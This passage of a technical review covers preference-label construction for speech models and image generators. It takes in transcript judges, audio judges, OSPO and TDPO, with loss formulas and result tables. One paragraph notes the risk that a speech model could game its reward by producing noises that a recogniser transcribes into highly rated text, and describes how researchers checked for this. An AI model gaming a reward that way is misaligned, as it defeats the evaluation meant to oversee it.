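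The model's ability to stop at the right time transferred badly. Replay length rose almost fivefold, and the model needed a higher padding multiplier, 2.6, in live use. The last row compares the model's text stream with Whisper's transcript of its speech, as a rough measure of pronunciation. By this measure, pronunciation improved slightly for the first voice and got worse for the second.

Wu and colleagues think the cause is a mismatch in the audio. The loss includes only text tokens, but the model predicts those tokens partly from the preceding audio, so a preference pair still depends on the voice. The second model trained on conversations in which its own earlier turns were in someone else's voice. The two voices were fairly similar, and early trials suggested that training could diverge with a very different one.

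### Raters who read the conversations

For the human evaluation, English speakers from several regions talked to the original Moshi and the trained one, for about four hours in total with each model. Other people then read the transcripts and rated each conversation from 0 to 4 on coherence, engagement and helpfulness. The analysis used 99 conversations per model.

In conversations of about 30 seconds, the trained model was rated more engaging, coherent and helpful. In conversations of about 90 and 120 seconds, it was still rated more engaging, but the results for coherence and helpfulness were mixed. The researchers point out that most of their preference pairs corrected the first bad reply in a conversation, so the training focused on how conversations begin.

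The transcripts gave the start and end of every turn, so a careful reader could spot a late reply or an interruption, but nobody rated the voice. The word error rates show that Whisper could still recognize the words, but a flat or unpleasant voice can be intelligible. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation may under-represent acoustic qualities. They suggest adding listening tests and ratings from the people who held the conversations, who were the only ones to experience the model's timing directly.

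### Ranking recordings by their transcripts

Lin, Shivakumar and colleagues (2024) had already used a transcript judge to train a speech model in *Align-SLM*, without turning any text into speech. The model, TWIST, continues a spoken passage and has no text stream. Given about three seconds of an audiobook, it generated several continuations. Whisper transcribed each one, and the language model Mistral 7B rated the transcript from 1 to 5 for how likely and meaningful it was as a continuation. A continuation that scored at least 3 could become the preferred response, and one that scored 1 or repeated itself too much could become the rejected one. The researchers then applied these labels to the generated speech and used it to train TWIST with DPO.

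Here the text is a transcript of the speech, so no table or heading can be lost in synthesis, and both responses come from the same model. The larger version of TWIST improved from 75.4% to 86.8% on an automatic test of whether the model prefers a story ending on the right topic. In a listening test by Lin and colleagues, with 100 prompts and ten raters for each clip, meaningfulness rose from 3.48 to 3.73 out of 5, so listeners noticed the improvement that the transcript judge selected for. The original audiobook continuations scored only 3.50 when the researchers passed them through the same speech units, probably because they depended on earlier parts of the book.

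The choice of transcript score mattered a good deal. In trials with a smaller model, Lin and colleagues first preferred whichever transcript was most predictable to a language model. Training on these preferences cut the perplexity of the output from 114.9 to 52.1, but accuracy on the story-topic test fell from 69.7% to 67.7%. When they used Mistral's ratings instead, accuracy rose to 74.2%.

Training on audio tokens worked well for Lin and colleagues, and for Maimon and colleagues with the SWAG endings, but it made Moshi worse. The most likely reason is that the tokens encode different things. TWIST sorts speech into 500 kinds of sound unit that mostly capture content, while Moshi's tokens have to reproduce the whole sound, including the voice. A preference based on content therefore applies to most of what a TWIST token encodes but only to part of what a Moshi token encodes. None of the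 three studies tested this explanation directly.

### What a transcript judge gets wrong

Speech recognition adds its own errors to the judge's. In Ge and colleagues' test, for example, Whisper garbled Kimi-Audio's answers. Lin and colleagues ended each prompt at a word boundary because a partial word at the join could cause recognition errors. Wu and colleagues discarded transcripts with recurrent errors, such as strings of meaningless letters. Both measures remove obvious failures but miss wrong words that make sense in context.

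During training, a model might also learn to exploit the recogniser and the judge together, by making noises that people hear as nonsense but Whisper transcribes as text the judge rates highly. Lin and colleagues checked for this with MOSnet, which predicts how listeners would rate audio quality. The scores stayed level or rose slightly, and the listening test is further evidence that the continuations made sense to people.

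A judge that reads only transcripts cannot assess how a reply sounds. When Wu and colleagues had Mistral Large 2 score how well Moshi followed instructions, they told it to ignore requests to whisper or change tone. They also asked it to check that replies were lively and not "lazy or tired", but it could judge this only from the wording, so "Oh, that's exciting" would pass even if Moshi had said it in a bored voice.

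Transcripts could include notes on vocal cues and background sounds. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) used language models to judge speech models from transcripts with such notes. The judges ranked the speech models in broadly the same order as people did, but sometimes disagreed with people on the qualities that the notes described.

Judges that process the recording itself have so far not been a reliable replacement. In the same study, when GPT-4o Realtime and Gemini 2.5 Pro compared recordings on vocal and background cues, their correlations with human judgments were close to zero (0.10 and 0.04). On the newer *ParaPairAudioBench* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026), which uses 5,175 pairs of clips to test style, speaking rate, emphasis, age and gender, audio judges trailed people by 32 percentage points on average. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) found that six speech judges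 consistently rated louder audio higher and favoured content-rich speech more strongly than human listeners did. A transcript judge cannot favour louder audio, so it may be the better choice for labels about accuracy or safety when the recogniser gets the words right.

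## Tone and emotion as things to be labelled separately

A user tells a voice assistant, "My father went into hospital last night," and it replies, "Tell me what happened." The reply sounds concerned in a grave voice and callous in a cheerful one. A text label cannot record which version is better, because both have the same transcript.

If both recordings are equally clear, they can differ in the first section's sum for rendered pairs only on $q$ (how much listeners like the voice itself) and $f$ (how well the voice suits the text). A cheerful voice may score higher on $q$, because people tend to like it, and still lose the comparison on $f$ because it suits this reply so badly.

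Using a neutral voice for every answer can still change which one people prefer. Suppose answer A is "I'm so sorry, that must have been frightening" and answer B is "Visiting hours are usually in the afternoon." A reader may well prefer A, but a flat voice makes A sound insincere and is fine for B, so a listener may prefer B. Broukhim and colleagues tested more expressive voices, but none of those voices adapted its emotion to the reply, so the test doesn't show how matching the tone to the reply would affect the label.

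### Separate pairs for words, sound and emotion

Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, built separate preference pairs for each quality. Their model transcribes what the user said, writes a reply and then speaks it. They took conversations from Switchboard, a collection of about 300 hours of telephone calls. For each turn, they sampled ten written replies and ten spoken versions of each reply. Automatic scorers then chose the pairs.

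| Quality | Scorer | Preferred | Rejected | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Qwen2.5-72B, reading the text and scoring it from 0 to 10 | Above 6 and not repetitive | Below 5, or repetitive | 51,100 |
| Sound quality | UTMOS, which predicts how natural listeners would find a clip | Highest score | Lowest score | 32,000 |
| Intelligibility | A speech recogniser's word error rate | Fewest errors, at most 25% | At least 5 points more errors | 61,000 |
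| Emotion | Emo2Vec, which compares the emotion in two recordings | Closest to the person's real reply | Furthest from it, by at least 2% | 21,600 |

In the last three rows, both recordings in a pair have the same words. Intelligibility pairs concern content lost in the recording, sound-quality pairs concern $q$, and emotion pairs concern $f$.

Emo2Vec measures $f$ only indirectly, because the person on the telephone usually gave a different reply from the model's. In one example, a user mentioned having been somewhere for two weeks. The person on the telephone replied "Oh, my gosh! So, who?", while the trained model wrote "Oh, well, I'm glad you're doing well." The surprise in the person's voice would not suit the model's sentence.

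To use all four sets with DPO, Arora and colleagues split the log-probability of a spoken reply into a part for its text $T_y$ and a part for its audio $A_y$:

$$\ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \approx \ln \pi_\theta(T_y \mid x) + \ln \pi_\theta(A_y \mid x, T_y)$$

Content pairs train only the text part, so their labels never have to hold for a recording, which avoids the transfer problem. The other pairs train only the audio part, and they cannot reward better wording because the wording within each pair is the same. Arora and colleagues saw no gain from applying the content labels to text and speech together, much as Wu and colleagues found with Moshi.

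Joint training used the pooled sets. No pair has an overall label that weighs, say, warmth against clarity, so the balance between qualities depends partly on how many pairs each quality has. Emotion pairs make up only 13% of the total.

### What the rewards did alone and together

Each result in the second row below comes from a model trained only on the pairs for that quality. The content score is a smaller Qwen model's rating of the transcribed replies. Emotion rank is a system's average position when the researchers ordered five systems by how closely their emotion matched the human recording, so lower is better.

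| Training | Content score | UTMOS | Word error rate (%) | Emotion rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.18 | 2.16 | 6.1 | 2.29 |
| Matching pairs only | 6.33 | 3.06 | 3.3 | 1.98 |
| Content, sound quality and intelligibility | 6.29 | 2.85 | 1.0 | – |
| All four | 6.33 | 2.85 | 1.7 | 3.00 |

Each kind of preference pair improved the quality it targeted. Pooling the pairs kept about three-quarters of the gain in sound quality and lowered word errors more than intelligibility pairs did alone. But the emotion rank became worse than it was before any preference training, even though the pool included emotion pairs. Arora and colleagues therefore claim consistent joint gains only for content and naturalness.

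They suspect that the content labels pushed the model towards safe, generic replies, which leave little to express. In one example, a user described a problem from when they went into teaching. The other person on the call asked what grade they had taught, whereas the trained model said, "Yeah, I think that's true." The sound-quality and intelligibility pairs may also have contributed, if UTMOS and the speech recogniser favour calm, careful speech.

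The model trained without emotion pairs has no emotion rank. The emotion pairs may therefore have helped a little without making up for damage from the other pairs. A rank also shows only the order of the systems, so a fall from 2.29 to 3.00 could reflect a slight difference in emotion on many replies or a large one on fewer.

Without any human listeners, Arora and colleagues used UTMOS and Emo2Vec both to choose the training pairs and to measure the results, so a model could raise its scores by learning the scorers' quirks. They acknowledge that automatic scorers may be biased, and their results come from a single training run.

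They also trained a model that speaks in two-second blocks while it listens. It has to start talking before it has planned the whole reply, but the label covers the whole reply, so they added up the log-probabilities of the blocks. The content score rose only from 5.95 to 6.00. They report only measures of content for this model, so it is unclear whether emotion labels work for a model that speaks in blocks.

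### When one label covers both words and sound

*WavAlign* tried the opposite arrangement as a baseline, combining content and delivery into one preference label. An AI judge scored eight spoken answers to each prompt from 1 to 5, once for content and once for delivery. *WavAlign* then averaged the two scores and paired the best answer with the worst if their averages differed by at least half a point.

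An answer that scores 5 for content and 2 for delivery averages 3.5, and one that scores 2 for content and 4 for delivery averages 3. The first becomes the preferred response, and DPO on all its tokens then trains the model towards the worse delivery. This conflict could be common, because when people rated repeated answers from two models, content scores varied about two to three times as much as delivery scores. Content will therefore often decide the average.

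VStyle tests whether speech has the requested style and shows suitable empathy. The table gives scores on it for two models.

| Training | VITA-Audio | Kimi-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.55 | 2.56 |
| Example answers only | 2.59 | 2.71 |
| DPO on all tokens | 1.22 | 1.70 |
| DPO on text tokens | 2.56 | – |
| Examples plus preferences on text tokens | 2.91 | 2.90 |

DPO on all tokens ruined the delivery, but preference training on audio with Arora and colleagues' pairs improved it, at least according to automatic scorers. One likely reason for the difference is that both recordings in each of their pairs had the same words, so a recording with worse delivery could not be preferred for its wording. The two studies also used different models and scorers, and neither team tried the other's pairs.

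The last row of the table is the method that the *WavAlign* team recommends. The model learns delivery by imitating example recordings, while preferences change only its choice of words. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{examples}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text preferences}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.8\;\sigma\big(k(R_{\max}-3)\big)\,\frac{\text{Var}(R)}{4}$$

At each step the model produces four spoken answers, and an AI judge scores them from 1 to 5. $R$ is the set of scores, $R_{\max}$ is the highest, and $k$ sets how sharply the weight rises once an answer scores above 3. If all four answers get the same score, the variance is zero, so the model learns only from examples. Preferences count most when the scores are far apart and at least one answer is good. The researchers also smooth $\lambda$ over time, and examples always get at least a fifth of the weight.

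Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied both the training scores and the VStyle results, and this overlap favours the method. But in blind comparisons, people also found the method's speech more natural than the original VITA-Audio's 66.2% of the time and less natural 20% of the time.

The team avoided preferences for delivery partly because AI judges were poor at ranking it. The next table shows the correlation between each judge's ranking of repeated answers to the same prompt and people's ranking, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation.

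| Judge | VITA-Audio: content | Delivery | Kimi-Audio: content | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

The gap is partly because the deliveries differed less than the content did, and small differences are harder to rank. A developer who builds preference pairs by sampling one model repeatedly will have the same problem.

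### Choosing a delivery before speaking

Another approach is to have the model choose how a reply should sound before it speaks. EMOVA, for example, first produces an emotion label and then speaks accordingly. But a label such as "sad" is coarse, and a reply may need to move from sympathy to practical advice. *Bridging What the Model Thinks and How It Speaks* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the label with a list of numbers that its model, SASLM, recomputes for each word. Because the intended tone is not expressed in words, a developer cannot read or correct it as they could an emotion label.

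The numbers come from the model's internal state as it writes the reply. Training penalises carrying more information than the speech needs, to discourage repetition of the words. It also penalises abrupt changes in the numbers from one word to the next. A simple classifier trained to identify emotion was right 18.1% of the time from the isolated words, 41.4% from the model's internal state and 64.5% from the new numbers. Much of the information about how to speak a reply therefore comes from its context, which a synthesiser given only the reply's text does not receive.

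Wang, Wei and colleagues then used preference pairs to refine the delivery. SASLM wrote one reply, spoke it several ways and scored each version for emotion, prosody and naturalness. A synthesiser without access to the conversation also read the reply aloud. Versions that scored above this reading became preferred responses, and those that scored below it became rejected ones. A separate check covered word errors. The pairs therefore record whether a delivery improves on plain text-to-speech.

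On EchoMind, a test of empathetic conversation, the emotion in SASLM's voice matched that of its words in 35.6% of replies. The figure was 30.6% for EMOVA and 21.4% for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, whose language component SASLM uses. EMOVA is built on a different model, so its lower score does not show that hidden numbers work better than a stated emotion.

Most of the improvement came before the preference stage, which raised the overall rating only from 4.31 to 4.33 out of 5. With a judge ten times larger, the rating rose to 4.38. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave these ratings, and in *WavAlign*'s test its rankings of delivery had little relation to people's, so a gain of 0.02 is weak evidence of improvement. However, Wang, Wei and colleagues report that human ratings supported their broader comparison of systems.

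### Judges trained to compare deliveries

Ge and colleagues took SageLM's acoustic labels from the synthesiser's settings. In *UniSRM*, Wang, Yang and colleagues combined several ways of making such labels. To label general quality, they had different synthesisers read the same text and added a human recording to the set. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored each version on fidelity to the text, similarity to a reference speaker, expressiveness and naturalness, and the version with the higher total became the preferred one.

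The emotion labels came from actors' recordings of sentences spoken in known emotions. For each recording, GPT-4.1 wrote a scene in which the sentence and its emotion would make sense, and the recording became the preferred response. The rejected response had the wrong emotion, the wrong words or both, and was either another recording or synthetic speech. The wrong emotion is known in advance, so nobody has to judge whether a voice sounds sad enough. Another set of comparisons used conversations, with rejected replies that had the wrong content, speaker or emotion.

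The table below shows how often the trained judge, also called UniSRM, chose the labelled winner. The last two columns show the results of always choosing the clip with fewer word errors or the higher UTMOS score.

| Test | UniSRM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fewer word errors | Higher UTMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same text, general quality | 65.1% | 60.7% | 59.2% | 50.2% |
| Fit to a scene, English | 85.6% | 67.3% | 61.4% | 33.2% |
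| Fit to a scene, Chinese | 91.3% | 63.5% | 56.9% | 48.2% |
| Fit to a conversation | 88.9% | 82.4% | 84.1% | 40.5% |

The high scores on scenes and conversations overstate how well UniSRM judges tone. Counting word errors alone gets 84.1% on conversations, so most of those pairs can be judged without considering emotion. On English scenes, choosing the clip with the *lower* UTMOS score would be right about two-thirds of the time. The preferred clip in the scenes was always a human recording and the rejected one was often synthetic, so a judge could do well partly by recognising synthetic speech. Wang, Yang and colleagues guarded against this in the conversation set by synthesising some of the preferred replies.

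The general-quality test is closer to an ordinary choice between deliveries. Three people checked each pair, and the researchers kept it only if most of them agreed with Gemini's label. UniSRM's accuracy of 65.1% was therefore measured only on pairs that passed this check, and it may be lower on unfiltered pairs.

Song and colleagues independently tested UniSRM against human choices on Chinese speech. It picked the preferred clip in 80.8% of pairs with obvious differences and 63.3% of pairs with subtle differences in delivery. Guessing would give 50%. On the subtle pairs, their own judge scored 65.4% and the best general model, Qwen3.5-Omni, scored 67.6%. Even Qwen3.5-Omni would therefore mislabel about a third of the subtle pairs, although at least seven of ten listeners had agreed on every pair.

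Judges do much better when they rank whole systems, because individual errors partly cancel. In *AudioJudge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2026) tested general audio models as judges without training them. On SpeakBench, whose tasks include speaking with a particular accent or emotion, they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash three separate prompts, one covering only the words, one only tone and expression, and one only clarity and fluency. A majority vote of the three produced a ranking of 13 systems that had a correlation of 0.91 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for a single prompt covering everything.

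GPT-4o Audio reached 0.93 on another test by Manakul and colleagues. They converted written chatbot conversations to speech and kept the readers' votes as the correct answers, so the score does not measure agreement with listeners. They intended the test to assess content, and the score shows that the model can recover readers' preferences from speech.

On single pairs, GPT-4o Audio did worse than guessing when asked which of two clips was faster (46.9%) or whether two pronunciations matched (46.0%). Giving it four solved examples and joining all the clips into one recording raised its scores to 55.3% and 66.5%. Two people scored 77.8% and 69.5% on the same tasks.

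Order and length also biased the judges. When Manakul and colleagues played each pair of clips in both orders, GPT-4o Audio chose the second clip as faster both times in 49.2% of pairs. On one test of naturalness, it chose the first clip both times in 33.5%. When people had rated two spoken answers as equal, it chose the longer one 49.3% of the time and the shorter one 37.9%. Developers can play each pair in both orders and discard it if the winner changes. Using the same text for both clips makes their word counts equal, though one delivery may still take longer.

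### When a label for the words is enough

Labelling tone separately may not be worth the effort if users mostly want information. In *Mind the Gap*, Li, Held and colleagues (2025) invited 484 people to speak to AI models about anything they would expect a voice assistant to handle, and collected 7,500 votes on which of two answers they preferred. They conclude that 77% of use fell into categories where people spoke mainly because it was efficient, not because their voice conveyed something text could not.

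That 77% matches the total for three categories in a sample of 100 recordings that the researchers classified by ear: questions about facts (50%), requests for advice (17%) and tasks such as summarising a book (10%). Casual chat accounted for 16%. With only 100 recordings, the 77% has a margin of error of about eight points. The figure also includes advice as efficient use, although Li and colleagues say that giving advice requires emotional understanding. Without advice, the share drops to 60%.

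The votes also suggest that content matters most. People's favourite system transcribed their speech and passed only the text to Llama 3, so the model never received their tone of voice. Of the 100 explanations the researchers examined, 31% mentioned detail, 24% helpfulness and 11% accuracy. The study shows that a model can often do without the user's tone, but because every system answered in writing, it could not show whether users care about the tone of a spoken answer. Paid participants trying out an assistant are also less likely than ordinary users to bring it real bad news.

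A text label is more likely to be enough when the two answers differ more in content. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader's preferred answer leads by 1.0 on content, but the shared voice suits it less well and reduces its lead by 0.4. It still leads by 0.6 and wins about 65% of the time. If it leads by only 0.2 on content, the same voice puts it 0.2 behind and the label flips. A label that separates a correct dose from a dangerous one can therefore still be right when the voice is awkward, while a label based on slightly kinder wording may not be.

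Even a factual question can need a tone label, so sorting requests by topic will not reliably identify the pairs that need one. A text label can teach the model to answer "What are the survival rates for this cancer?" with the right figure, but not how to say that figure to someone who has just been diagnosed. To teach that, the developer needs listeners to choose between recordings of the same answer in different tones.

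## Images and videos generated from a wanted and an altered description

Developers of image generators often decide the preference label before generating the pair, much as Thonet and colleagues did with text meant for speech. Suppose a user asks for "a red cup left of a blue plate". A language model swaps the colours to make a second description, "a blue cup left of a red plate". The first description is better because it is what the user asked for. The developer generates an image from each description and labels the first image as preferred. In training, both images count as responses to the original request.

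This can fail in three ways. If the swap has no effect on the generator, both images show a red cup and a blue plate, and the label is arbitrary. If the generator fails on the original request, the preferred image is wrong. Even when both images match their descriptions, one may be better lit or framed, and training may then reward the lighting instead of the colours.

Image generators often give objects the wrong colours or positions. GenEval tests for this by running an object detector on generated images. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *OSPO* that the model Janus-Pro-7B gave two objects their requested colours 67% of the time and their requested positions 78% of the time. On the same test, Saeidi, Luo and colleagues (2025) measured 15% for colours and 9% for positions with the older Stable Diffusion 2.1, in *Dual Caption Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models*.

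These errors reverse labels less often than they occur. Suppose a generator swaps the two colours in a third of its images, independently of the prompt. Both images are then right in 4/9 of pairs. In another 4/9, exactly one is wrong, so both images show the same colours and the label is arbitrary. Both are wrong in only 1/9 of pairs, which reverses the label. Many real errors are milder than a full swap. If the original prompt produces a blue cup and a blue plate, that image still matches the prompt better than a correct image of the altered prompt does, because it has one colour right rather than none.

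### How OSPO builds and filters its pairs

Earlier methods such as SILMM generate several images from one prompt, have the model score them, and pair the best with the worst. Oh and colleagues analysed 16,000 samples made this way and found many pairs in which both images got exactly the same details right and wrong. OSPO makes such pairs rarer by altering the prompt.

Janus-Pro can generate text and images and answer questions about images, so it handles every step itself. It writes 25,000 prompts and makes three altered versions of each. For the prompt "a blue house and a purple cat", the *replace* version substitutes new objects or attributes ("a green house and a yellow cat"), the *swap* version exchanges two of them ("a purple house and a blue cat"), and the *drop* version removes one ("a blue house").

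The model then expands the original and altered prompts together, giving both the same setting. In one example, the house has a porch and the cat lounges on wooden steps in both versions. This should make the two images more alike, although the model still draws them separately. The expansion can also add unintended differences. A sample in the instructions is meant to change only the size of a watermelon, but the large one has a deep green, striped rind and the small one has bright green, mottled skin.

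To filter the pairs, the model turns the original prompt into yes-or-no questions and answers them for each image. An image $y$ gets this score:

$$S(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k(y), \qquad s_k(y) = p(\text{yes}\mid y,q_k) - p(\text{no}\mid y,q_k)$$

$K$ is the number of questions, $q_k$ is one of them, and $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to an answer. Oh and colleagues discard a pair if the preferred image scores below 0.6, or if the rejected image gets a positive $s_k$ on every question. From the remaining pairs for each prompt, they keep the one whose preferred image scores highest. The next table applies these rules to the cup and plate, with invented values.

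| Image | Red cup? | Blue plate? | Cup on the left? | $S$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred, as requested | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.80 | Passes |
| Preferred, but the cup is blue | −0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.20 | Pair discarded |
| Rejected, colours swapped | −0.9 | −0.8 | 0.7 | −0.33 | Passes |
| Rejected, but the swap had no effect | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.80 | Pair discarded |

The rules catch most failures to follow a prompt. A preferred image can still get one detail wrong and pass, because values of 1, 1 and −0.1 average 0.63. No question concerns lighting or framing, so the filter does not control for differences in beauty.

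The training set contained 20,000 samples. If the filter removed all the prompts missing from that set, then all three pairs failed for a fifth of the prompts, so at least a fifth of all pairs failed. Oh and colleagues don't say how many pairs failed because of the original prompt and how many because the alteration had no effect.

The model's answers agreed with those of InternVL3.5-14B, a stronger model, 87% of the time. Agreement was lowest for layout, at 80%, so spatial relations such as "left of" are harder to check than colors such as "red". Filtering with the stronger model's answers instead barely changed the training results.

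### Training on the objects in the picture

Janus-Pro generates an image as a sequence of tokens, each covering a small part of the picture. Most of the tokens in an image of a cup and plate may show the table and wall, which have nothing to do with the label. Oh and colleagues therefore give more weight to the objects. They locate them from the model's attention, a measure of how strongly each image token depends on words such as "cup". The score of an image is

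$$\ell(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} (1+\alpha m_t)\,\ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the original prompt, $y_t$ is token $t$ of image $y$, $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The value $m_t$ runs from 0 for background to 1 for an object. With $\alpha = 1$, an object token counts up to twice as much as a background token. The loss for one pair is

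$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln\sigma\big(\beta[\ell(x,y_w)-\ell(x,y_l)]-\gamma\big) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{|y_w|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|}\ln\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})$$

The first term comes from SimPO, a variant of DPO without the frozen reference copy. The margin $\gamma = 2.5$ means that the preferred image's scaled score ($\beta = 5$) must be clearly higher than the other image's. The second term, with $\lambda = 2$, trains the model to reproduce the whole preferred image, including the background.

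### What the pairs taught Janus-Pro

The following scores come from T2I-CompBench++, which uses automatic checkers to compare images with their prompts. SILMM and OSPO both started from Janus-Pro-7B.

| Quality | Before | SILMM | OSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Shape | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Texture | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Position in the picture | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
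| Number of objects | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Actions and states | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Complex scenes | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

The gains are largest for the attributes that are easiest to alter in a few words. Oh and colleagues attribute the small gains in the last two rows partly to an insensitive measure. On GenEval, whose prompts differ from the training prompts, the overall score rose only from 0.80 to 0.83. Twenty people rated images from 27 prompts and gave OSPO the highest marks for correct objects, correct attributes and image quality.

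The next table separates the effect of the added detail from the effect of filtering and choosing pairs. The attribute score is the average of the scores for colour, shape and texture.

| Added detail | Filtering and selection | Attribute score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.418 | 0.796 |
| No | No | 0.618 | 0.816 |
| No | Yes | 0.641 | 0.823 |
| Yes | No | 0.716 | 0.813 |
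| Yes | Yes | 0.756 | 0.831 |

With added detail, unfiltered pairs produced almost nine-tenths of the full gain in the attribute score. Labels made by construction were therefore usable despite their errors, as one would expect if most errors make a label arbitrary and few reverse it. Without added detail, filtering the pairs but not selecting the best one even lowered the attribute score, from 0.618 to 0.549.

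The added detail mattered more than the filter, but the reason is unclear. The shared setting may have reduced unrelated differences between the images. The longer prompts also made the preferred images more faithful to the request, which alone could have improved training.

The term for reproducing the preferred image also mattered, since without it the GenEval score ended at 0.794, slightly below its starting value. The extra weight on objects had a smaller effect, raising GenEval's position score from 0.795 to 0.828. The same ablation lists the position score before training as 0.570, but the main results list 0.78 for position and 0.57 for counting, so the ablation probably shows the counting score by mistake. If so, the whole method improved the position score by about five points, not 26.

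### One image with two captions

Xian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs*, avoid unrelated differences between two images by using only one. They take an existing image $x$ with an accurate caption $c_w$ and have Gemini 2.0 Flash write a mismatched caption $c_l$. Training then teaches the generator that $x$ goes with $c_w$ and not with $c_l$. They call the DPO version TDPO, for text preference DPO.

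Its derivation starts from how probable the model makes a caption, given the image. If the captions come from a fixed dataset, Bayes' rule gives

$$\ln\frac{p_\theta(c\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(c\mid x)} = \ln\frac{p_\theta(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)} - \ln\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

where $p_\theta$ is the model in training and $p_{\text{ref}}$ its frozen copy. The last term depends only on the image, so it cancels when one subtracts the score for $c_l$ from the score for $c_w$. The result is

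$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO}} = -\ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{p_\theta(x\mid c_w)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c_w)} - \beta\ln\frac{p_\theta(x\mid c_l)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c_l)}\right)$$

The image's beauty does not affect the comparison, just as a listener's liking for a shared voice does not. The comparison depends on how well each caption fits the image, which is what the label records. The captions do introduce a new risk, because Xian and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini's alterations can be unnatural, and a model might learn to recognise awkward wording instead of a mismatch.

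Xian and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model. In training, such a model receives an image with random noise added and predicts the noise, using the caption as a guide. TDPO uses the prediction error in place of the probabilities above, which are too hard to compute, and widens the gap between the errors under the wrong and right captions. The model could widen this gap without limit by getting worse under the wrong caption, and image quality did fall after several hundred steps. They fixed this by capping the error under the wrong caption.

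They also trained on ordinary image pairs, some of them made from the same altered captions. The preferred images came from a dataset generated by DALL·E 3, and the researchers generated the rejected ones. All models in the table were first fine-tuned on the dataset's images. The figures show how often each model's image scored higher than the original Stable Diffusion's for the same prompt. CLIP measures how well the image matches the text, and the other two predict which image people would prefer.

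| Second stage of training | CLIP | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 63.3 | 73.8 |
| Image pairs, altered caption | 54.1 | 49.9 | 64.9 |
| Image pairs, caption unchanged | 52.3 | 46.4 | 63.3 |
| Image pairs, altered caption, stronger generator | 48.7 | 64.1 | 73.4 |
| One image, two captions (TDPO) | 57.3 | 70.2 | 78.8 |

The second and third rows differ only in whether the rejected image came from an altered caption, and their results are similar. The model therefore seems to have learned mostly from other differences between DALL·E 3's images and its own, even when trained on the altered-caption pairs. When Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated the rejected images, the predicted preferences recovered, but the images matched the text less well than without training on any pairs. This is the clearest evidence that unrelated differences can overwhelm a label assigned by how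 the pair was made. OSPO's pairs are less prone to this problem because the same model generates both images.

Xian and colleagues tested the effect of dropping one type of alteration at a time. Removing changes to spatial arrangement, which matter for the cup and plate, caused little overall harm and improved a related method called TKTO. They suggest that "left" and "right" are ambiguous when the caption doesn't specify a viewpoint. They had also told Gemini to avoid colour changes, so their results provide little evidence about swapping red and blue.

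A pair made from one image and two captions contains no information about which of two pictures looks better. Xian and colleagues also trained TDPO on images that people had preferred in Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset. The resulting model beat the original in 57.1% of comparisons scored by CLIP and 69.9% scored by HPSv2. An earlier study that simply fine-tuned the model on preferred Pick-a-Pic images reported 54.7% and 85.7%. Although two captions can teach a model to follow a description, it may learn more about appearance by imitating good images.

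### Removing words at random

In *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*, Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025) degrade the prompt without making it false. Their method, DDSPO, deletes 40% to 70% of the words at random, so the request for a cup and plate might become "red cup plate". A frozen copy of the generator produces one image from the full prompt $c$ and another from the degraded prompt $c^-$.

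Training then compares predictions at individual steps of noise removal instead of treating each finished image as the target. For the preferred image, the model learns to stay close to the frozen copy's prediction under $c$. For the rejected image, it learns to increase this quantity:

$$\|\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_l,c^-)-\epsilon_\theta(x_l,c)\|^2 - \|\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_l,c^-)-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_l,c)\|^2$$

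$x_l$ is the rejected image with noise added, and $\epsilon$ is the noise that the model in training ($\theta$) or the frozen copy (ref) predicts. Training moves the model away from the frozen copy's prediction for the degraded prompt. Every term uses the same noisy image, so the image's composition influences the direction of the update less, as with TDPO.

Kim and colleagues compared random deletion with two kinds of rewrite by the language model LLaMA 3. One was meant to make the image match the text less well, and the other to make the image less attractive. GenEval and T2I-CompBench measure how well the image matches the text, while HPSv2 and PickScore predict people's preferences.

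| Degraded prompt | GenEval | T2I-CompBench | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.425 | 0.315 | 26.88 | 21.11 |
| Words removed at random | 0.505 | 0.382 | 27.28 | 21.36 |
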